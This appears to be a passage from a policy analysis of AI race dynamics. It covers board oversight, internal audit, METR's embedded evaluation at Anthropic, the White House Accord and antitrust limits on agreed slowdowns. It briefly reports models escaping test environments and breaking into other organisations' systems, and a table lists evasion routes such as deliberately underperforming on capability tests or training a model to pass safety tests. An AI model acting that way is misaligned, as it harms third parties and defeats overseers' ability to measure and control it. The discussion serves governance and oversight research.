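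The trust would matter more to a rival if the trustees had power over a specific promise. Anthropic could, for example, publish a pledge to hold back as long as named competitors did, and amend its charter to require the trustees' consent before dropping the pledge. A competitor's lawyers could then see in the charter exactly who could break the promise. In an assurance game, that could give the competitor a reason to expect restraint. The trustees can currently replace directors, but a competitor cannot know when they would do so, or whether the founders and staff would let them.

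## Board oversight, internal controls and outside evaluators

Trustees and directors can restrain a company only if they know what it is doing, and most of what they know comes from managers who are trying to keep up with rivals. Internal controls, board committees and outside evaluators give them other sources of information. These can help a company make better decisions about its own risks, but most internal controls cannot prove to rivals that the company is keeping a promise, because rivals cannot see them.

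### How a warning reaches a decision

Suppose an engineer notices that a model in training has tried to escape its test environment. The engineer tells a team leader, who decides whether to treat this as a software bug or a safety problem. If it looks like a safety problem, a safety group investigates and advises an executive. The executive decides whether to delay the work and whether to tell the board. The board can overrule the executive only on matters that reach its agenda.

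Competition can stop the warning at any of these steps, even if nobody lies. The team leader has a deadline, and the safety group may have days for work that needs months. The executive has to weigh a delay that is certain against a danger that may never materialise. Small losses at each step add up. If four people each pass on a serious warning 80 per cent of the time, the board hears 41 per cent of such warnings. If a race lowers each person's rate to 70 per cent, the board hears 24 per cent. A separate channel that carried half of all warnings straight to the board would raise that 24 per cent to 62 per cent.

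OpenAI has had trouble at the last two steps. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Neither account proves that competition was the reason.

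### Lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett adapts a model of risk management that is common in banking and other industries. It divides the work between three groups, with the board above them:

- Operating staff, such as the researchers and product teams who build the models, are responsible for the risks they create and run the everyday controls.
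- A separate risk function, which might include a chief risk officer, lawyers and safety specialists, advises the operating staff and challenges their judgement.
- Internal audit checks whether the other two groups are doing their jobs, and reports directly to the board instead of to senior managers.

Schuett argues that this division would expose risks that nobody is managing and give directors a better view of what managers do. In the engineer's case, internal auditors could sample old bug reports for safety problems that team leaders had misfiled, without having to judge whether the model was dangerous.

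In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett adds that auditors could receive confidential reports from worried staff. He also accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if auditors can recognise bad practices. The first two problems are likely to be worse in a race, when managers have more reason to resent delay. Most of the evidence on whether separate risk officers reduce risk comes from banks.

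The auditors also need directors who have time to listen to them. A board risk committee, a small group of directors who specialise in the company's main dangers, can question auditors without executives in the room. It would have to meet often. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing its concerns about the model, so a committee that met quarterly could have missed the whole decision.

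Protected reporting lets employees raise a warning without going through their managers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, and it forbids retaliation. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer who first notices a problem may not be covered.

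Bonuses can undermine these controls by rewarding managers for skipping safety work. Suppose a manager will receive a $1 million bonus for releasing a model this quarter, and skipping a test adds a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident. If the company takes back the bonus after an accident, the manager's expected loss from skipping the test is only $20,000. The penalty would have to be $50 million for the expected loss to equal the bonus. A company can avoid this problem by paying the bonus only if the manager completes the safety review, whether or not an accident follows. Microsoft took a similar approach to cybersecurity in 2024, when it began to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress against security plans.

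### The White House Accord

Six companies promised a version of this system on 29 September 2026, when they and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the people who signed for the companies:

- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
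- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia

No Chinese developer signed, and nor did Microsoft or Amazon.

The Accord has four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. The table compares them with the lines of defence.

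| Layer in the Accord | Closest part of the lines-of-defence model | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking | Operating staff | Which results should stop training or a release |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure staff fix problems | The risk function and internal audit combined | Whether the team is independent of senior managers |
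| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | None, since all three lines are inside the company | What the outsider can see and publish |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of these groups | The board | Whether the committee must halt dangerous work |

The internal controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in ways their developers did not intend. The wording on hacking followed incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed.

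Combining the risk function with internal audit is the main departure from Schuett's model. A team that helps design a control is a poor judge of whether it works. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) does give the board committee reports from "internal and external auditors", so a company could satisfy the Accord with a fully independent audit department, but it could also do so with a team that answers to the head of research.

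The companies are free to ignore the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It has no deadlines, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

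None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops its models, so a company in a prisoner's dilemma could comply fully with the Accord and still race, though it would have better information about the danger. The Accord is also based on the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg made that argument against a coordinated slowdown, which may be why he could sign the Accord.

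It may be more useful indirectly, because all six companies have now said publicly what a responsible developer should have, and shareholders, journalists and courts can ask why a particular company lacks it.

### OpenAI's new procedures

OpenAI went further than the Accord in November 2026. The changes it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* determine who has to persuade whom, even though they look technical.

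It now requires safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The people who want to proceed therefore have to show that the model is safe enough, whereas otherwise a worried engineer would have to show that it is dangerous. This makes the most difference when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic says they often are.

OpenAI also reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The earlier review matters more for the race between developers, because they use unreleased models in their own research, and a dangerous one could be in use for months before a release review.

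The third change is a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had reason to want one, because its kill switch had failed, according to a TechSpot headline about the September pause. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. If executives spend two days debating whether to stop an expensive training run, a faster switch saves little time. The system is most useful if a duty officer can use it without asking permission or having to justify the cost afterwards.

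These procedures should improve OpenAI's own decisions, but they do much less to reassure its rivals. Rivals can read that a halt system exists, but they can't see who has used it or which safety cases failed. OpenAI can also change the procedures without anyone else's agreement.

### When directors are liable, and how shareholders vote

Delaware law gives directors a personal reason to make sure warnings reach them. Under a rule from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting the company's most important legal risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its reports.

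Shareholders had little success with this rule until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received positive listeria tests over several years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, and the results never reached the directors.

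In 2021 a Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way to hear employees' complaints about it. After the first crash, the directors treated the accident largely as a publicity problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson to hear staff concerns.

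Such suits still rarely succeed. The original Caremark opinion called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" because shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. A board with a committee, regular reports and minutes will usually be safe even if it decides badly. Shareholders also have to find evidence before they can question anyone, and a 2025 change in Delaware law limits most of them to formal records such as board minutes. The cases against Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors never went to trial.

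The courts also distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a suit over a major cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, partly because the directors had not allowed the company to break any law. Laws like SB 53 could therefore make a difference, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. A director who knowingly let managers ignore the framework would be tolerating a breach of the law.

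If an AI developer's directors never discussed containment after the incidents of 2026, they would be in roughly the same position as Blue Bell's directors. Directors who heard a full report and chose to continue would probably win in court. The rule therefore helps a warning like the engineer's get from the executive to the board, but puts little pressure on the board to slow down. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court extended the duty to executives, who must report serious warnings in their own area. That duty could apply to an executive who withholds a safety warning.

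Shareholders can also propose reforms at annual meetings, though the votes are usually advisory. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and their ethical guidelines for it. The proposals won 37.5 per cent of the vote at Apple and 43.3 per cent at Netflix. A proposal that year for a new board committee on AI won about a tenth of the vote at Amazon. None of the three proposals asked a company to slow down. Investors may be more willing to ask for information than to tell a board how to organise itself, but three votes are weak evidence.

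A shareholder proposal at Meta or Alphabet can win the support of most outside shareholders and still fail, because the founders hold a majority of the votes. Anthropic's founders now have the same protection. But many large investors own shares in several rival companies and could submit the same proposal at each, which no single company's board can do.

### When executives consult AI instead of the board

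AI may make boards less informed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive facing a difficult decision, such as whether to buy another company. The directors can help, but asking them makes the executive look less able and therefore more likely to be dismissed. The executive can avoid that risk by asking an AI model in private instead.

In the model, a problem's difficulty and the executive's knowledge are random numbers between 0 and 1. The executive is stuck when the difficulty is greater than the knowledge, which happens half the time. AI working on its own can solve any problem with a difficulty up to √κ, so it solves a share κ of the problems on which the executive is stuck. If κ is 0.36, for example, AI can solve problems with a difficulty up to 0.6, including 36 per cent of those on which the executive is stuck.

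A simplified example shows how AI can make an executive less willing to ask the board for help. Suppose the executive gains 1 from solving a problem and loses 2 by losing the job, the board's help works 80 per cent of the time, and keeping quiet carries no risk of dismissal. Without AI, keeping quiet gains the executive nothing, so the executive asks for help as long as the chance of dismissal for asking is below 40 per cent. If AI can solve 36 per cent of these problems, keeping quiet is worth 0.36, and the executive asks only if the chance of dismissal is below 22 per cent. The company loses when the executive keeps quiet, because the board's help would have solved 80 per cent of the problems.

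Shareholders who want the executive to keep sharing information with the board must therefore choose a friendlier board, which sometimes keeps an executive it should replace. Ferreira and Li find that monitoring weakens and pay falls, and that the executive is no better off because the lower pay exactly offsets the safer job. The company loses value if AI mainly replaces the board's advice, but may gain if AI mainly makes the executive more capable.

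Directors can use AI too, but this would reverse the effect only if AI helped them more than it helps executives. In a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), Ferreira writes that this is unlikely, because chief executives use AI every day and most independent directors work part-time.

Nobody has tested these predictions on actual boards, and the model leaves out competitors. It also concerns problems that the executive finds first, whereas safety warnings usually come from more junior staff. The model still points to a weakness in the Accord's independent committee. If the committee relies on executives for its information, the tougher it is, the less they will tell it. The committee depends less on what executives choose to share if auditors and staff can report to it directly.

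### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator can in principle do both jobs. Until recently, most evaluators tested a finished model or read a document the developer had written. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model take shape in training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees.

The Accord requires less than the embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman had promised earlier in September. A company must get an outside assessment, but it could do so without giving the assessor anything like an employee's access.

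Anthropic's arrangement is the better documented. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's model broke into.

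Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about safety but can require METR to withhold certain sensitive information from the public. METR can then say that Anthropic required this and whether its findings depended on the withheld information.

Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Accenture is a less obvious choice because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and because it also earns money by helping companies adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation,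 and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors' authority comes from law.

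The objection about authority is the most serious, because a company could end the arrangement just when the findings became embarrassing. Amodei now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could prevent that. The social ties matter less if METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, as it has done repeatedly.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic withheld

In May 2026, before its staff worked inside Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it was reassured by its own tests and by the absence of public reports that the model had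 automated any important field of research.

The next review covered the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued in August that this risk was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that appeared only in the private version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

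The reviewers wrote this review under older terms, with access only to Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. A company that wanted only praise would probably have used the veto, so this is some evidence of good faith.

The autumn assessment was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

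| How METR measured the speed-up | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from benchmark scores | 1.9 |
| Range of statistical uncertainty (95 per cent) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

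Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

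The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold of 2 for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. When reasonable estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, whether a company has passed 2 is a judgment made by whoever writes the report, and a company in a race has a reason to favor a lower estimate.

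On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The review may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic did not say so. The admission was unlikely to help sell shares, which makes it more credible.

An outside evaluator can also improve a company's work before writing anything, because preparing material for the evaluator can expose mistakes that the company's own controls missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 records of model activity had found three incidents in which its models entered other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff who were later collecting material to share with METR found records the search had missed,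 and that these revealed a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

### What would convince a rival

METR's work has clearly helped with Anthropic's decisions and with what the public knows about them. Persuading a competitor to hold back is harder. In the assurance game described earlier, a company should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose the company initially puts that likelihood at 50 per cent, and an evaluator then reports that the rival is keeping its promise. If the evaluator clears 95 per cent of honest companies, it must also catch at least 53 per cent of cheats for the report to raise the company's estimate above two-thirds. If the initial estimate is 30 per cent, the evaluator must catch about 80 per cent of cheats.

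Nobody knows whether evaluators can do that well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI model might try to escape human control. Developers do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check, and training may only teach a model to do well on the tests. METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment.

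A promise about pace should be easier to check than a promise about safety. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, a factor of 1.5 to 2.8, excludes 1, so METR could tell that Anthropic had sped up on that measure but could not have distinguished a factor of 1.6 from one of 2.5. METR also relied on about a year of scores, which is slow for this purpose. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint can fail if a company builds a lead before its rival finds out. Embedded evaluators who could see when a large training run began would notice a breach much sooner.

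The other difficulty is secrecy, because the details that would best convince a rival are often the ones that would help it catch up. Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions. A rival therefore has to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence, so METR's independence matters more for convincing rivals than for improving Anthropic's own decisions. An evaluator with similar access to several developers could compare them and tell each one whether the others were keeping their promises, without sharing their research.

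## Agreements between rival companies: proposals, record and antitrust law

An evaluator can tell a company whether its rivals are keeping a promise only if the rivals have made one. AI developers have proposed such promises since 2018, and in 2026 several of their leaders called for a joint slowdown. American antitrust law may forbid the kind of agreement that companies are most likely to keep.

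### From assisting a rival to pacing the industry

OpenAI made the earliest promise, on its own, in its 2018 charter. It was concerned that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Felstead (2025) examines this "assist clause" in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, as part of a study of competition law.

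In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race with fewer teams is usually safer. When µ = 1, e = 1 and no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the risk of disaster is 67 per cent with three teams and 50 per cent with two. A company that joined its rival would remove one team from the race.

The clause is unlikely to have that effect. Felstead points out that OpenAI did not define a value-aligned project or say how close to AGI is close enough. It gave only a "typical" trigger (a better-than-even chance of success within two years) and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival qualified. If Cowen is right that the heads of the main developers do not trust each other with powerful AI, none of them would readily call another's project value-aligned. The clause also applies only when another project is about to build AGI first,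 so OpenAI could keep competing in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, proposed something closer to a joint agreement. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor without human help, it argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own work if the other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the essay's requirements for a pause. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it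 and who decides.

Amodei's essay of September 2026 proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei accepted that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" without government support.

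By November, Amodei was asking for legislation that would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also pace the most advanced development and set speed limits to stop recursive self-improvement from becoming complete. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed companies can build AI safely. This position is hard to reconcile with the Institute's interest in a temporary pause five months earlier. The White House had made a small start on the third step by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

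### What a pacing agreement would limit

Amodei combines two ideas of pacing, a checkpoint and a speed limit on progress. At a checkpoint, a company takes enough time to make a model safe, and outside evaluators confirm that it is. This requires an accepted test of safety, which Cotra doubts anyone has. To set a speed limit, companies would need an accepted measure of how capable a model is, or of something that determines capability.

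Computing power is the easiest of these to count, because chips and electricity leave records. But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which suggests that a cap on training compute would miss much of the progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap set at that figure would not have slowed their development. Even a lower cap would become less effective over time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every six months, companies under a fixed cap could still do the equivalent of four times as much training each year as the year before.

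Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so an agreement could limit the total compute a company uses for research. That limit would be harder to check than one on the size of a single training run, because companies also use the same chips to serve customers and run safety tests.

| What an agreement could limit | What an evaluator would need | How a company could get round it |
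|---|---|---|
| Compute in one training run | Records of chips and power | Better algorithms |
| Compute for all research | Records of how staff and AI agents use every chip | Label research as customer service or safety work |
| Scores on capability tests | A hard test that no company has trained for | Make a model underperform, or keep the best one private |
| Research done by AI without human review | Access to internal logs | Have staff approve the work without reading it |
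| Progress past a safety checkpoint | An accepted test of safety | Train the model to pass the test |

Test scores come closest to measuring what people are worried about, but they would reveal a breach slowly. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If developers agreed to slow this to a doubling every eight months, task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year instead of eightfold. A company that secretly kept to the old pace would be only 19 per cent above the limit after two months, and would take eight months to reach double the limit. If the measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, rivals could not be confident of a breach before then. An agreement based on scores would therefore probably also need embedded evaluators who could see training runs.

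### How companies kept earlier joint promises

Companies have made joint promises before, mostly at a government's request. The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, and nine more companies later joined. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

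Because the study scored disclosure, a company that protected its weights well but kept quiet about it would get no credit. Companies also have a better excuse for silence about security than about any other subject. The scores therefore show that a rival relying on public information could not have told which companies were keeping their promises, but they don't prove that companies broke them.

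At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was in effect a joint promise to stop, although each company would set its own threshold.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent. Much of the shortfall therefore came from omitting measures that a competitor had already adopted. Almost no company had quantified the risk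 it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

The criteria are stricter than the promises made in Seoul, so a company can score low without breaking those promises. But the companies were vaguest about the one promise that could have made them fall behind their rivals. In February 2026, less than two years after Seoul, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause.

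In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published a letter asking all developers to halt their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks none could be confident that the others would follow, which would make this a failure of assurance. The developers may equally have thought a pause pointless, as Amodei says he did.

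Cooperation has gone better where it did not affect any company's pace of development. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, funds independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information about risks, but it has published few details of how this works. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Felstead notes that they tested only models that were already public, so the tests did not reveal any dangers before release.

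### Why an agreement to slow down looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement existed, the court does not consider whether the competitors had a good reason for it.

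Agreements to limit output are suspect because they usually raise prices. If the four main bakers in a town agree to bake a fifth less bread, customers compete for what is left and pay more for it. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly could similarly hurt customers by giving them a worse product for the same subscription price.

Competing bakers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and competition law deliberately keeps them there because their customers benefit. An agreement to slow down that got AI developers out of a prisoner's dilemma would have the same structure as a cartel. Both would benefit the companies involved, so distinguishing them requires looking at the effects on everyone else. A company that proved in court how much it gained from joint restraint might help the plaintiffs.

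In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence similar to the one AI developers would like to use for a slowdown. The society's ethical code banned competitive bidding. The engineers made a race-to-the-bottom argument that price competition would lead to cheap, poor work and endanger the public. The Court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so judges could not accept that it was too dangerous for one profession.

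Felstead sees some merit in the view that AI is different because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. A court might be more lenient towards a pause triggered by a failed safety test. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale, and the developers would be asking a court for an exception that the engineers did not get.

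Courts have not applied the automatic rule where an industry could not exist without some joint restraint. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised that sports teams must agree on things like the number of players to have a match to sell. The analogy to AI is weak because companies already sell models without any agreement on pace.

### Research, standards and a slowdown

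Most cooperation on safety carries much less legal risk than an agreed slowdown. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold joint testing, incident reports and shared safety research under the rule of reason. The companies would have to keep commercial secrets out of the exchange. An engineer can warn a rival that a certain training method makes models deceptive, but should not say when their own company's next model will go on sale. Keeping such information private can be hard, because a rival with access to an unreleased model may learn how soon it will be ready.

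Good intentions do not make other kinds of agreement legal. Two companies that promised not to undercut each other's prices so that both could afford safety research would be fixing prices. If one took business customers and the other took consumers to avoid duplicating work, they would be dividing the market.

Common testing standards have some protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a 1993 law that requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason. Those that notify the government are also liable only for ordinary damages if they lose, rather than the usual triple damages. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the sale or supply of a product. Companies could probably agree on how to test a model's ability to design a virus, but it would be harder to defend a further agreement not to release models that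 failed.

The antitrust risk of a slowdown depends on who commits to whom. Felstead analyzes four versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If one model failed a safety test, several developers would stop work on that model and similar ones, investigate, and resume once they met set safety thresholds.

| Version | What companies promise | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides alone under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
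| Mutual auditor | Each contracts separately with the same auditor, and pauses if its own or a rival's model fails | Uncertain, because one company's failure still limits another's output |
| Pausing agreement | All contract with each other to test, notify and pause | High, with automatic illegality possible |
| Legal requirement | Nothing to each other; each obeys the law | None |

Commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but as Felstead observes, they would also prove an agreement between competitors. The safest private version in the table has the least effect on a prisoner's dilemma. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a company that broke a pausing agreement could argue that the agreement was void and escape the penalty.

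In an assurance game, companies might not need a contract. Each could announce that it would hold back as long as its rivals did, and evaluators could report on all of them. Anthropic's safety policy already includes roughly this kind of promise. Courts have held that companies do not break antitrust law merely by watching each other and acting alike, but a public offer followed by a public acceptance starts to resemble an agreement.

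Under the assist clause, OpenAI could decide by itself to stop competing, but it would need a rival's consent to start assisting that rival. The two companies would then have an agreement that took one of them out of the market. Felstead concludes only that the clause could raise an antitrust problem, since the details would decide the case.

### Who can sue, and how much it matters

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the Sherman Act, and the department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private customers can sue, so a promise of federal leniency does not remove the risk of a lawsuit. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

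Suppose a court found that a slowdown had made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 20 million people for a year. Their loss would be $480 million, and the tripled award would be $1.44 billion, about 0.14 per cent of the value of a trillion-dollar company. A developer that really expected the race to end in disaster could afford to pay that, so the threat of damages is a poor excuse for continuing to race. Years of litigation, an order to end the agreement and possible criminal charges against executives are better reasons for a company's lawyers to object.

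Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests. This agrees with Felstead's view of research and testing, so competition law does not explain why companies have shared so little before release, though it better explains why they have no binding agreement on pace.

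### Letters, waivers and laws

Companies could first submit their plan to the Justice Department under its business review procedure. The department replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its position. In 2025 Felstead saw no legal barrier to AI developers requesting a review, and suggested that they may have feared the department would decline to state its position, which would leave them more uncertain and draw its attention. Even a favourable reply states only what the department intends at the time, and it does not stop customers or states from suing.

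The Justice Department and the FTC could also publish general guidance. Their 2000 guidelines offered "safety zones" to partners that together held no more than 20 per cent of a market, and to research ventures with at least three independent rivals. The leading AI developers together would probably not fit either zone, and the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In a March 2026 article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed new guidance committing the agencies to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. By June the agencies had opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and in several submissions commenters asked them to protect safety work.

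A waiver would give more certainty, depending on what it covered. In September, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let engineers compare test results and discuss what a slowdown might involve, but it would not clearly protect the slowdown itself.

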